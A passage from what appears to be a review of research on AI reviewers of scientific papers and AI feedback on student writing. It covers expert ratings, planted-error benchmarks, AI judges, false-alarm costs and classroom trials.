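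A further 28 comments praised AI reviewers for reading code. One concerned a wireless health monitor that, according to the paper, took up to 800 readings a second. Gemini noticed that the supplied program paused for half a second in each cycle, which would limit it to about two readings a second. Two experts judged the criticism correct, significant and well supported. One said that a human reviewer would not have opened the code, and that the core data were wrong if the authors had used this code. They may not have, because authors sometimes release a different version of a program from the one that produced their results.

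The AI reviewers' comments also showed specialised knowledge. A chemistry paper claimed "stereo-controlled" changes to drug molecules, meaning control over the three-dimensional arrangement of their atoms. GPT-5.2 pointed out that the paper did not report the proportions of the different arrangements. An expert agreed that this was important for one of the compounds and noted that the human reviewers had not mentioned it. The models' comments were often right about what a technical term requires authors to show but wrong about what colleagues would ask for in practice, so the models' trouble with norms does not come from a general ignorance of specialised fields.

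Much of this value depended on access to the files. Authors had submitted code for 74% of the papers, and the AI reviewers had the tools to open and run it. A model given only a paper's text could not have found the half-second pause.

### PeerReview Bench and the limits of an AI judge

Repeating 469 hours of expert work for each new model would be expensive. Kim and colleagues therefore built PeerReview Bench, an automatic test on 78 of the papers. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's items that an AI judge passes on all three questions. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' best items that the AI reviewer also raises. The F1 score combines them:

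F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| AI reviewer (up to five items) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6 |

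The newer version of each model family scored no better than the older one, but a low F1 is hard to interpret. The human reviewers' best items average ten per paper, so a reviewer limited to five will usually miss many of them, however good it is. Valid criticisms that no human made also add nothing to recall. With a limit of fifteen items, GPT-5.4's recall rose to 42.3% and its F1 to 58.6. No human reviewer took the test, but one human raises only about 26% of another's criticisms, so a recall of 38% looks respectable.

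A more serious problem with the precision figures is that the AI judge seems to have passed too many items, and the excess was much larger for some models than for others. Experts had passed 60.0% of GPT-5.2's items, 53.1% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 50.2% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's, while the AI judge passed 88.9%, 75.5% and 53.4% respectively. The agents ran on slightly later software for the benchmark, but that seems unlikely to have added 29 points to GPT-5.2's score and only 3 to Gemini's.

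AI judges agreed with an expert about as often as a second expert did, but overall agreement can hide poor performance on the cases that matter most. As a judge, GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 items that both experts had called incorrect. It also rejected 41 items that both had called correct, often because something in the paper answered part of the criticism. Kim and colleagues think it favoured AI-written items, since AI wrote 10 of the 13 it wrongly accepted. But AI also wrote 25 of the 36 incorrect items, so the counts are weak evidence of favouritism.

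The researchers tried three AI models as judges. The models agreed with one another on significance for 85% to 89% of items, but with the experts for only 54% to 65%, so using several AI judges would not replace experts. The AI markers of psychology assignments showed a similar pattern. The benchmark may help developers compare versions of one system, but its precision scores should not be read as the share of comments that a scientist would find useful. The same caution applies to the 95.5% precision of the team's tool, CMU Paper Reviewer, which outscored two rival services on the team's own benchmark.

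### Authors as judges

*GOODPOINT* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measures the quality of feedback by the responses of the reviewed paper's authors, who know the paper best and have to decide what to do about each comment. A comment succeeds if the authors accept it as valid and say they will act on it, either by revising the paper or in future work. The researchers collected reviews and replies for about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and used GPT-4.1 to label each exchange.

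They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on this material to write better feedback. They then asked 13 authors, mostly PhD students, to rate AI comments on their own papers.

| AI model | Comments rated | Accepted as valid | Authors would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65 | 72.3% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 62 | 58.1% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 65 | 41.5% | 32.3% |

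Training seems to have helped, but there were so few comments that the improvement over the untrained model could be due to chance on both measures. The improvement was clearer in the authors' ratings of how specific and helpful the comments were. The larger Gemini model still scored higher throughout.

In a larger test, Mun and colleagues trained another model to predict how authors would respond to comments. It predicted success for 45.8% of GPT-5.2's comments, 37.9% of Gemini 3 Flash's, 14.7% of the trained Qwen model's and 8.0% of the untrained one's. These figures are only predictions, and the model that made them can be wrong, having learned from replies to human reviewers.

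Authors' ratings of comments on their own papers, in a different field, support the finding about false claims of omission. Authors replied that the paper already contained what the reviewer asked for to 2.1% of the human ICLR reviewers' comments that they accepted and 1.3% of those they rejected. For the three AI models, the rates were 3.1% to 8.1% for accepted comments and 4.6% to 24.2% for rejected ones.

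However, the authors replying to human reviewers wanted those reviewers to recommend their paper, so they had good reason to be polite and to promise changes. The 13 authors faced no consequences for what they told the researchers about an AI comment, so they could be blunt. Authors can also reject a sound criticism because they dislike it, or accept a poor one because it is easy to satisfy. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that incentives and lack of time shape authors' replies, and suggest measuring what authors actually revise. Comparing the manuscript before and after review would show whether authors made the changes they promised, but an expert would still have to judge whether those changes improved the paper.

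## Tests with planted and known errors

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study could rate only the criticisms that reviewers had made, so if every reviewer, human and AI, had missed the same fatal flaw, the ratings would have been just as good. To count missed flaws, a researcher needs a list of the flaws in a paper, and the surest way to have one is to plant them. The researcher alters a paper in known places, gives it to an AI reviewer and measures recall, the share of the alterations that the review mentions.

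*Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that an AI reviewer also can't look up a planted error online, because nobody has written about it. With web access, the reviewer could still find the original paper and compare it with the altered version.

Planted errors are less useful for measuring precision, because even good papers have flaws of their own. A comment that matches no planted error may be a false alarm or may identify a real flaw, so someone has to check it.

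### How the choice of error sets the difficulty

The easiest errors to catch make a paper contradict itself, so a reader can find them by comparing two passages. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted one such error for *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) by changing 14 galaxies to 140 in an astrophysics abstract, while the body of the paper still listed 14.

Deletions are hard to detect because they leave nothing to compare. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) removed the sentence that explained how a psychology study had calculated its main measure. The remaining text reads smoothly, and only a reader who knows what such a paper should contain will miss the sentence. Broken inferences are hard to detect because each sentence may look fine by itself, so the reader has to work through the reasoning. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues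 (2026) made some arguments circular and left a necessary case out of others.

In one of the first tests, in 2023, Liu and Shah put one deliberate error into each of 13 short papers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 did poorly when asked to review those papers and better when asked to look for errors. Xi's team then automated the method. They took 623 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list each paper's main claims and write errors that would undermine them. A fresh copy of the same model then judged whether each error was too easy and tried to find it in the paper. The team discarded any error that the copy judged too easy or found, which left 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's. The final test had 713 altered papers with one error each, 448 by Gemini and 265 by GPT-5, so some of the original papers appear twice.

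Five models could each name up to ten suspect passages per paper, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, finding the error with its first guess in 9.0% of papers, within its first three in 19.2%, and within ten in 39.1%. The other models found it within ten guesses in 19.8% to 35.2% of papers.

These scores cover only errors that one strong model had already missed, so they don't estimate how many ordinary errors GPT-5 would miss. Later models have scored much higher on other tests. In three studies from 2026, GPT-5.5 found about 60% to 80% of the planted errors, depending on the papers and the instructions. But those tests didn't filter errors as strictly, and most set no limit on the number of comments, so the rise from 39% doesn't reliably measure progress.

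### One hundred errors in psychology papers

Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten published psychology papers. He drew them from a list of 62 kinds of error covering statistics, measurement, causal claims and how far results generalise. The models caught nearly everything in his first set, which made it useless as a test, so he made the next versions harder, mostly by deleting text. For example, he removed a statistical transformation from one paper that its analysis needed.

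| AI reviewer | Tested (2026) | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | June | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | March | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | June | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | March | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | June | 52 | 227 |
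| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | March | 36 | 200 |
| Reviewer3 | June | 30 | 125 |

Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial review services. With so few errors, a gap of three or four between two systems means little. The systems that caught more errors also tended to write more comments. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper at its best setting. Litvak did not check whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 19 fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but wrote less than half as much, so an author with little time might prefer it.

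Running the same model three times found no new errors, but pooling the different general-purpose models raised the number of errors caught to 91, and adding the two commercial services raised it to 93. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers repeat one another. The length of the reviews probably explains much of the difference. Three models that write five comments each will often pick the same obvious problems, but they can differ more when each writes dozens. Pooling also makes the list of comments very long. The nine general-purpose runs in the table produced 3,211 comments, or about 320 per paper before removing duplicates.

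All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one of them, Litvak had cut a paper's statements about preregistration (filing the study plan in advance) and its assurance that the authors had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Litvak connects the missed deletions with AbsenceBench, a test in which models struggled to identify what had been removed from a document even when they were also given the original. This is hard to fix because a reviewer that asks about missing material more often may also make more of the false claims of omission that Kim's experts complained about.

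Litvak says little about results by type of error, except that Refine.ink was among the best at finding problems with design, statistics and consistency, and among the weakest on causal claims and incomplete reporting.

### Four kinds of error in two fields

Zubeldia and colleagues give a fuller breakdown. They used 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, posted online in April and July 2026, after the training data of every model in the test ended. They planted 357 errors of four kinds, each at three levels of severity:

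- **Citations:** from a slightly wrong figure quoted from another paper (16.5% for 14.3%) to a reversed conclusion, such as calling an upper limit a lower limit.
- **Numbers:** from a small mismatch between abstract and body to percentages that add up to 115%.
- **Mathematics:** from a flipped sign in a minor term to an equation that adds quantities with different units.
- **General issues:** from a typing error to an abstract that contradicts the paper.

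Each paper had three altered copies, each with four errors, and a clean copy for counting false alarms. The table shows the percentage of errors found, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it. "Short request" means a one-sentence instruction to write a referee's report. "Full instructions" run to nearly 6,000 words and specify what the model should check and how.

| AI reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
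|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short request | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| GPT-5.5, short request | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 61 / 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short request | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full instructions | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
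| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full instructions | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Claude Code, full instructions | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 9 / – | 53 / – | 50 / – | 51 / – | 41 / – |

Skepthical, the team's own system, combines models from three companies, downloads cited papers, and checks equations with algebra software and arithmetic with code. Two small open-weight models found less than 3% of the errors in either field, even though other developers had trained them on conference reviews.

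The choice of model mattered most. GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro when both were given the same one-sentence request. A statement that "AI" catches a certain share of errors therefore means little without the model's name. With 15 papers per field, the totals are uncertain by about 5 to 9 points either way, and the figures for single kinds of error are often uncertain by 10 to 15.

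Citation errors were the hardest to find, especially in astrophysics. The ten stronger systems caught, on average, only 24% of the blatant citation errors there, compared with 54% of the subtle numerical ones. A wrong number usually contradicts something else in the paper, but a misreported source may not, so the reviewer must know or read the source to catch the error. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited astrophysics papers, but its logs show that it never did. Skepthical, which has to download them, found 47% of these errors.

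In machine learning, downloading gave no advantage. General knowledge of the field could expose more of the citation errors there, such as crediting a well-known method to the wrong paper, and the models' recall of that literature also seemed better. Results in a small field would probably be closer to those in astrophysics.

The labels "subtle" and "blatant" can mislead. Among general issues in astrophysics, reviewers found 54% of the subtle errors but only 41% of those in the middle group. The subtle ones included typing errors, which any careful reader can see, while the middle group included methods that didn't match the results and references to evidence the paper never showed.

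### Subtle flaws that models still miss

Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best system they tested was GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview, an open-source program from the University of Chicago that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary. On 24 papers, it found 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 given the whole paper and one prompt. With OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 caught 85% of the errors in experimental design or interpretation, 83% of the false claims and 70% of the broken arguments, but only 47% of the small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign or a wrong subscript.

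The test itself may partly explain that last result, which is surprising because a flipped sign seems easy for a computer to notice. When the researchers checked 40 of the planted errors by hand, they judged 33 to be real errors, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors at all. Most of the doubtful ones were altered numbers and empirical claims. If the same share held throughout the test, a reviewer that found every real error and ignored the rest would score only about 82%. Together, the six models tested found 83.3%.

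Figures have been a weakness too, at least for older models. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers and tested two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Neither reliably caught an error by checking the text against the figure it described, and they found fewer errors when given the figures. When simply asked for a review, both also missed every sentence in which Alharbi had reversed a trend, such as one saying that accuracy fell with depth when the tables showed it rising. Both models are well behind the current leaders, so the result is a reason to test newer models on figures but doesn't show how they would do.

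A model sometimes detects an error but leaves it out of its review. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a system, built on a small model, that mentioned the planted error in 27% of 115 papers. Most of its failures came from overlooking numerical inconsistencies and confusing cause with effect, but in some cases the system had recorded the error in its working notes and then dropped it. An author who can see the notes as well as the review would find some of these omitted errors.

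### Asking for errors instead of a review

Alharbi's result supports Liu and Shah's early observation. When Alharbi added one sentence telling the models to cross-check numbers, claims and figures, the share of errors the models found rose from 12.1% to 22.2%.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested stronger models and also measured how often the models' objections were wrong. Besides the one-sentence request and the full instructions, they tried a 471-word prompt that mainly named the four kinds of error to look for. The table gives results for the astrophysics papers. "False" is the share of a model's definite objections to the clean copies that were clearly wrong.

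| Model | Short request: found | False | Kinds of error named: found | False | Full instructions: found | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 1% | 53% | 19% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 9% | 69% | 17% | 61% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 7% | 21% | 27% | 37% | 6% |

When the prompt named the errors, detection rose by 8 to 16 points in astrophysics and by 12 to 38 in machine learning, but there were also many more false alarms. The full instructions removed most of these in astrophysics but not in machine learning, where 11% to 23% of the objections were false with either of the longer prompts.

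Part of the gain is an artefact, because the prompt named the kinds of error that the researchers had planted. A model directed to equations and citations may also check the rest of a paper less thoroughly. Gemini's detection of general issues in astrophysics fell from 27% to 11% when the prompt named the four kinds, and Claude Code's fell from 44% to 33%. An author could ask for an open review and a separate error check.

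Instructions also determined whether a model used its tools. Claude Code had the same software available throughout. Given only the one-sentence request, it read each astrophysics paper and replied, finding 29% of the errors. Given the full instructions, it wrote and ran 21 programs to check the papers' calculations and found 61%.

### False alarms and the cost of checking

Apart from the two small open-weight models, most systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' main comparison had false-alarm rates below 10%. Objections to the mathematics were by far the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, and the false ones made up half of all false alarms.

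These rates look better than those in Kim and colleagues' study, where experts rated 14% to 18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms as incorrect. But Zubeldia's count leaves out tentative objections, treats doubtful cases separately, and counts trivial points as correct if they are true. AI models also did most of the judging. On general issues, the judges agreed only moderately with one another (correlations of .32 to .58), and no person checked their verdicts on false alarms.

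In a hypothetical case, an AI reviewer lists 12 criticisms of a paper that has 10 flaws. Six of the criticisms identify different real flaws and six are wrong, so the author isn't told about four of the flaws and has to work out which half of the criticisms to ignore.

precision = 6 / 12 = 50%

recall = 6 / 10 = 60%

The author can correct six flaws before a journal or a reader finds them. The review doesn't mention the other four, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the corrected paper has no flaws. If each criticism takes 15 minutes to check, the author spends three hours in all, half of it on false alarms, which works out to 30 minutes for each real flaw found.

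Suppose the author then asks for more criticisms, and the next 18 include 2 of the remaining flaws. Recall rises to 80%, but precision falls to 8 out of 30, or 27%. The extra checking takes four and a half hours, or two and a quarter hours for each additional flaw. That time is well spent if one of the flaws is a wrong drug dose, but hard to justify if both are mislabelled axes.

The author's time costs far more than the AI review. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper in Litvak's test, and Skepthical cost $2.41 in Zubeldia's. Checking time varies with the kind of criticism. An author can dismiss in seconds a false claim that a table is missing, but may have to redo a derivation to dismiss a false objection to an equation. Objections to equations are also the most likely to be false.

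Users of a public version of OpenAIReview, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, complained most about false alarms. They liked 407 comments and disliked 283. Nguyen and colleagues had an AI model sort the disliked comments by likely reason, and checked a sample of its labels. The model attributed 109 dislikes to false alarms, 49 to trivial points, 43 to unreasonable demands for detail, and 63 to correct points that the author had apparently rejected. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so these counts don't measure how often the tool was wrong.

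### When AI writes the errors and marks the answers

Matching every comment to every planted error by hand takes too long, so all these studies used AI models to decide whether a comment had identified an error. The checks on that step are mostly reassuring. In *FLAWS*, the automatic scoring matched human judgement in 246 of the 253 cases on which two people agreed. One of Zubeldia's team checked 132 decisions about one paper without seeing the AI judges' verdicts and reached the same verdict on 127. In the other five, the judges had credited the reviewer with finding an error that the person thought it had missed, so the published rates may be slightly high. Litvak only spot-checked his matches and did not verify all 100 errors by hand.

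A more serious worry is that AI models also wrote most of the errors. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model may invent mistakes that other models notice easily, in which case the tests would overstate how well AI reviewers catch the mistakes people make. Filtering has the opposite effect, since *FLAWS* kept only errors that a model had missed. Nobody knows how common each type of error is in published papers. Litvak spread his errors evenly over his categories, but if incomplete reporting is much more common in real papers than arithmetic slips, a reviewer that caught 71 of his 100 errors could catch a much smaller share in practice.

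Tests with planted errors also leave out much of a reviewer's job. A lack of originality, for example, is harder to plant than a wrong number. When Nguyen and colleagues sorted human and AI comments on real conference papers, people had written 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty and the paper as a whole. A high detection rate is therefore evidence that a tool is good at finding errors, but only weak evidence that it can judge whether a paper is worth publishing.

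### Errors that nobody planted

Using real mistakes avoids the problem of artificial errors, but there is no complete list of the real mistakes in a piece of work. Researchers can only compare what different readers find.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four language models on 24 papers about whether a virus related to one found in mice causes breast cancer. In November 2025, GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash filled in a long questionnaire about each paper. Their answers to most questions were close to those of a panel of specialists. One question was about contradictions within the paper. A clinician-scientist in training, who was not one of the specialists, had found 13 contradictions, and no model found more than one of them.

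But GPT-5 found five real contradictions that the trainee had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found three. Together, the trainee and GPT-5 found 18, many more than either found alone. The trainee found 13 and GPT-5 found 6, with only one in common. GPT-5 also reported two that did not exist, so its precision was about 75%. Its recall was at most a third. The contradictions had little effect on how far the papers could be trusted, so these results don't show who would be better at finding one that would invalidate a paper.

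The models did far better when the researchers gave them only the passages, tables or figures that contained the trainee's contradictions. GPT-5 then found 12 of the 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. The researchers attribute the difference to the limited amount of text a model can handle at once, but this can't fully explain it, because they had chosen models that could take in a full paper along with the questionnaire. Supplying the right passages also removed the need to search for them, and in the original test the question about contradictions was one of 77. The result suggests that these models could recognise a contradiction much more easily than find one, which fits the gain Nguyen and colleagues got from having GPT-5.5 read a paper in pieces.

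A newer model's answers exposed errors in experts' work, although the model was not checking that work. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's answer.

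Wrong answer keys are common in this kind of test. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of 98 rejected questions from a well-known set of graduate-level physics problems. The experts traced 86 of the rejections to errors in the set and 8 to the model. In another set, 30 of the 50 questions contained errors. A low score on such a test may therefore be due more to the answer key than to the model.

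GPT-6 Astra was asked to solve problems rather than review solutions, but its results suggest another way to check a paper or a marking scheme, which is to have a model do the calculation independently and then look into any disagreement. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics test, models that had to mark strictly against a corrupted solution took marks off correct answers. Solving the question first could have exposed the error in that solution. The method works only where there are definite answers to compare, and a person still has to decide which is right. When Chandra and colleagues cut off its web access, GPT-6 Astra failed on three more problems, wrongly rejecting two of them as impossible to solve.

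## AI comments on student writing

The scientists who judged AI reviews of research papers could often recognise a false criticism. Students are less able to do so, because many of them ask for feedback when they cannot yet judge the work themselves. Studies of AI feedback on student writing measure three outcomes: whether the comments are accurate, whether students like them, and whether the next draft or later work improves. Success on one is little evidence of success on the others, because a student may like a comment that is wrong, and an accurate comment may change nothing in the next draft.

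### Whether the comments are accurate

In an early study, Steiss and colleagues (2024) compared comments from ChatGPT 3.5 and human experts on 200 history essays by US school pupils. According to The Hechinger Report, a US education news site, there were 16 experts, most of them very experienced writing teachers. Researchers rated both sets of comments out of 5 on several qualities, including accuracy. The experts averaged 4.0 and ChatGPT 3.6, although the raters could often recognise ChatGPT's comments by their style. ChatGPT advised one pupil to mention specific actions by organisations in the Montgomery bus boycott, when the pupil had already mentioned some. On another essay it seemed to confirm a factual mistake. Its comments were least useful to the weakest writers and to the strongest, who got few new ideas from them.

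Lo, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching AI's reach*, counted the errors in AI comments on 37 draft reports on local history by undergraduates in Hong Kong, each about 1,500 words long. An early-2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote one comment on each draft for each of nine rubric items. Two of the researchers checked all 333 comments against the drafts and judged 13.8% of them inaccurate.

The model's comments on referencing were much less accurate than that average. They accounted for 29 of the 46 inaccurate comments. Each of the 37 drafts received one comment on referencing, so 78% of these comments were wrong, compared with 6% of the comments on everything else. Typically, the model said that the citations were consistently formatted when they were not, or that a draft had a reference list when it had none.

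In Kim and colleagues' study, AI reviewers often claimed that a research paper lacked something it contained. In Lo and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo made the opposite mistake and reassured students that they had done work they had not done. Its wording often echoed the rubric, which described only top-level work. Lo and colleagues suspect that the model was repeating those descriptions instead of checking the draft, but they did not test this by changing the rubric.

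The comments also lacked detail. The prompt asked for examples from the draft, but 59% of the comments had none. Of the accurate comments that included examples, 69% illustrated only strengths. Students therefore saw much less evidence for the criticism, where they needed it, than for the praise.

*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for specific corrections. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 on 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language. The models' corrections usually addressed a real problem and were right more than 90% of the time, as were those of the human assessors. However, a language model judged the corrections. The human assessors sometimes had nothing to correct, but the models found a problem every time they assessed a criterion, so a student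 cannot tell from a criticism alone whether that part of the essay needs work.

### Longer comments and higher ratings

Newer models have done better in expert ratings. In *FOXGLOVE* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), 14 writing instructors commented on 69 essays by US pupils in their last year of school. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open-weight models followed the same instructions. Two college English instructors then rated 105 of the comments, on five essays, without knowing who had written each comment. The table gives their average ratings, from 1 to 5, for comments on particular sentences.

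| Quality | Instructors' comments | AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of content | 3.71 | 4.35 |
| Specificity | 1.96 | 3.80 |
| Actionability (clear next steps) | 2.21 | 3.61 |
| Clarity | 2.85 | 3.42 |
| Tone | 3.35 | 3.17 |

Much of the AI comments' advantage was associated with their length. Across the whole study, AI comments averaged 87 words and instructors' comments 38. When the researchers estimated the ratings for comments of equal length, the gap in specificity shrank from 1.85 points to 0.45 and the gap in actionability from 1.40 to 0.42. The advantage is still real, since a longer comment has room for an example and a suggestion, but instructors might close much of the gap by writing more, if they had time.

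The exact ratings are uncertain because there were only five essays and agreement between the raters was modest (a weighted kappa of about .36). The instructors were also writing comments for a study and had never met the pupils, so the comparison leaves out anything a teacher might add from knowing the student.

A standard readability formula put the instructors' comments at the reading level of a 14-year-old and the AI comments at university level. Instructors also asked almost four times as many questions per hundred words, and questions can prompt a writer to rethink a point instead of just changing a sentence. Instructors commented on 43% of the average essay, while GPT-5.2 and Claude each commented on more than 80%. A student who gets comments on nearly every sentence has to work out which comments matter.

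Each commenter also ranked the three most urgent points. When two commenters chose overlapping passages and both ranked them, their ranks matched only 38.5% of the time, compared with about a third if ranks were picked at random. Some of these pairs were two instructors and others were an instructor and a model, so the low agreement cannot be attributed to AI alone.

University markers often write little too. In OpRaise's comparison, human feedback on the psychology assignments averaged between 100 and 200 words, and AI feedback was three to eight times as long. At the top of that range, the AI feedback would be about as long as the assignment. Some people in OpRaise's focus groups welcomed the detail, while others said it might put them off. When the researchers held human and AI feedback to the same length, participants struggled to tell them apart.

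OpRaise's exercise tested whether people could recognise who wrote a comment, so their difficulty is not evidence that the AI feedback was accurate. A false comment can have the same tone and phrasing as a true one. One of the students in Hong Kong, for example, received a GPT-4 Turbo comment that the introduction "outlines the report's structure". A teacher could easily have written those words, and only someone who checked the introduction would discover that it had no outline. Testing a comment's accuracy means comparing it with the essay, as Lo and colleagues did.

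### What students prefer

In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality*, Liu, Simion and colleagues (2026) asked students in three computer science courses to choose between three pieces of feedback on their own work. One came from a teaching assistant or the course instructor, one from GPT-4, and one from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that can run on a laptop. The students did not know which was which.

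| Course | Students who answered | Preferred Llama | Preferred GPT-4 | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory programming | 176 | 54.5% | 30.1% | 15.3% |
| Operating systems | 80 | 61.3% | 15.0% | 23.8% |
| Writing course on AI | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the two large courses, the documents accompanied students' code, and teaching assistants wrote the human feedback. Students praised the AI comments for their headings, bullet points and detailed suggestions. They preferred the small model to GPT-4 by a wide margin, a reason not to treat popularity as a sign of accuracy. Nobody checked whether the comments were right or whether students used them.

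Students in the writing course wrote an eight-page report, and the instructor's comments quoted passages and gave page numbers. One student complained that an AI comment had recommended sources on generative AI from the early 2010s, when few relevant papers existed. All seven students correctly guessed which feedback was the instructor's, so familiarity with the teacher may have influenced their choice as well as the quality of the comments. The instructor spent about 21 minutes on each student and the operating systems assistants about 15, so the extra time is probably not the whole explanation.

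Other students, who did not know which comments came from AI, were less impressed with them. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which students rejected more than 40% of AI comments on their academic writing and less than 20% of their instructors' comments.

Knowing who wrote feedback can change how students rate it. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes an experiment by Nazaretsky and colleagues in which students rated feedback before and after learning who had written it. Their ratings of AI feedback fell once they knew, especially for how genuine it seemed. But *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) reviews studies with conflicting results, including one in which students trusted AI feedback more than a teacher's and another in which feedback written by a person and AI together got the highest ratings. When a survey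 labels the source of the feedback, it measures what students think of AI as well as what they think of the comments.

### Whether the next draft improves

In *Artificial intelligence and feedback in university education*, Grion, Doria and colleagues (2026) compared revised projects by 47 groups of trainee primary teachers at the University of Padua. They randomly assigned each group to feedback from OpenAI's o4-mini, from DeepSeek R1 or from two experienced instructors working together. The models had the course slides, the readings and a rubric that the students had helped to write. The same two instructors marked every project out of 30, before and after revision, without knowing which feedback each group had received.

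| Source of feedback | Groups | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors | 16 | 22.7 | 27.4 |
| o4-mini | 15 | 23.8 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16 | 24.9 | 28.0 |

Grion and colleagues conclude that o4-mini's feedback was practically equivalent to the instructors', meaning that the final marks differed by less than a point. However, 91% of the groups scored at least 27 after revision, which left almost no room for better feedback to produce a better mark. Improvement from first to final version is less affected by this ceiling, but the estimates are so imprecise that the true difference in improvement between the instructors' groups and o4-mini's could be more than four points in either direction.

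The study also had no group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt. In the questionnaire used for the second outcome, students were about equally positive about all three sources of feedback, which they could not identify.

In another randomised experiment, 70 graduate students revised an argumentative essay after feedback from a teacher or from AI. *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026) reports that AI feedback was of higher quality than the teacher's when the prompt told the model to reason step by step. But the essays improved by similar amounts whichever feedback students received, so the title goes further than the result. With three groups of about 23 students, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference.

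Lu and colleagues ran a much bigger trial of AI as an aid to human markers in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan between January and April 2025. Eleven teaching assistants commented on drafts by 354 students, with or without suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The researchers randomly assigned the assistants and their classes to one method for the first assignment, then switched them for the second.

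Students whose assistants had AI suggestions wrote better final drafts. Lu and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 0.50, meaning a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups, which would move an average student to about the 70th percentile. Final drafts averaged 69% with AI suggestions and 67% without, and the gap grew to 5 percentage points after adjustment for first drafts and other factors. Final marks had a standard deviation of about 17 points, so a 5-point gap is only about 0.3 standard deviations. The published figure presumably uses the smaller spread that remains after the adjustments.

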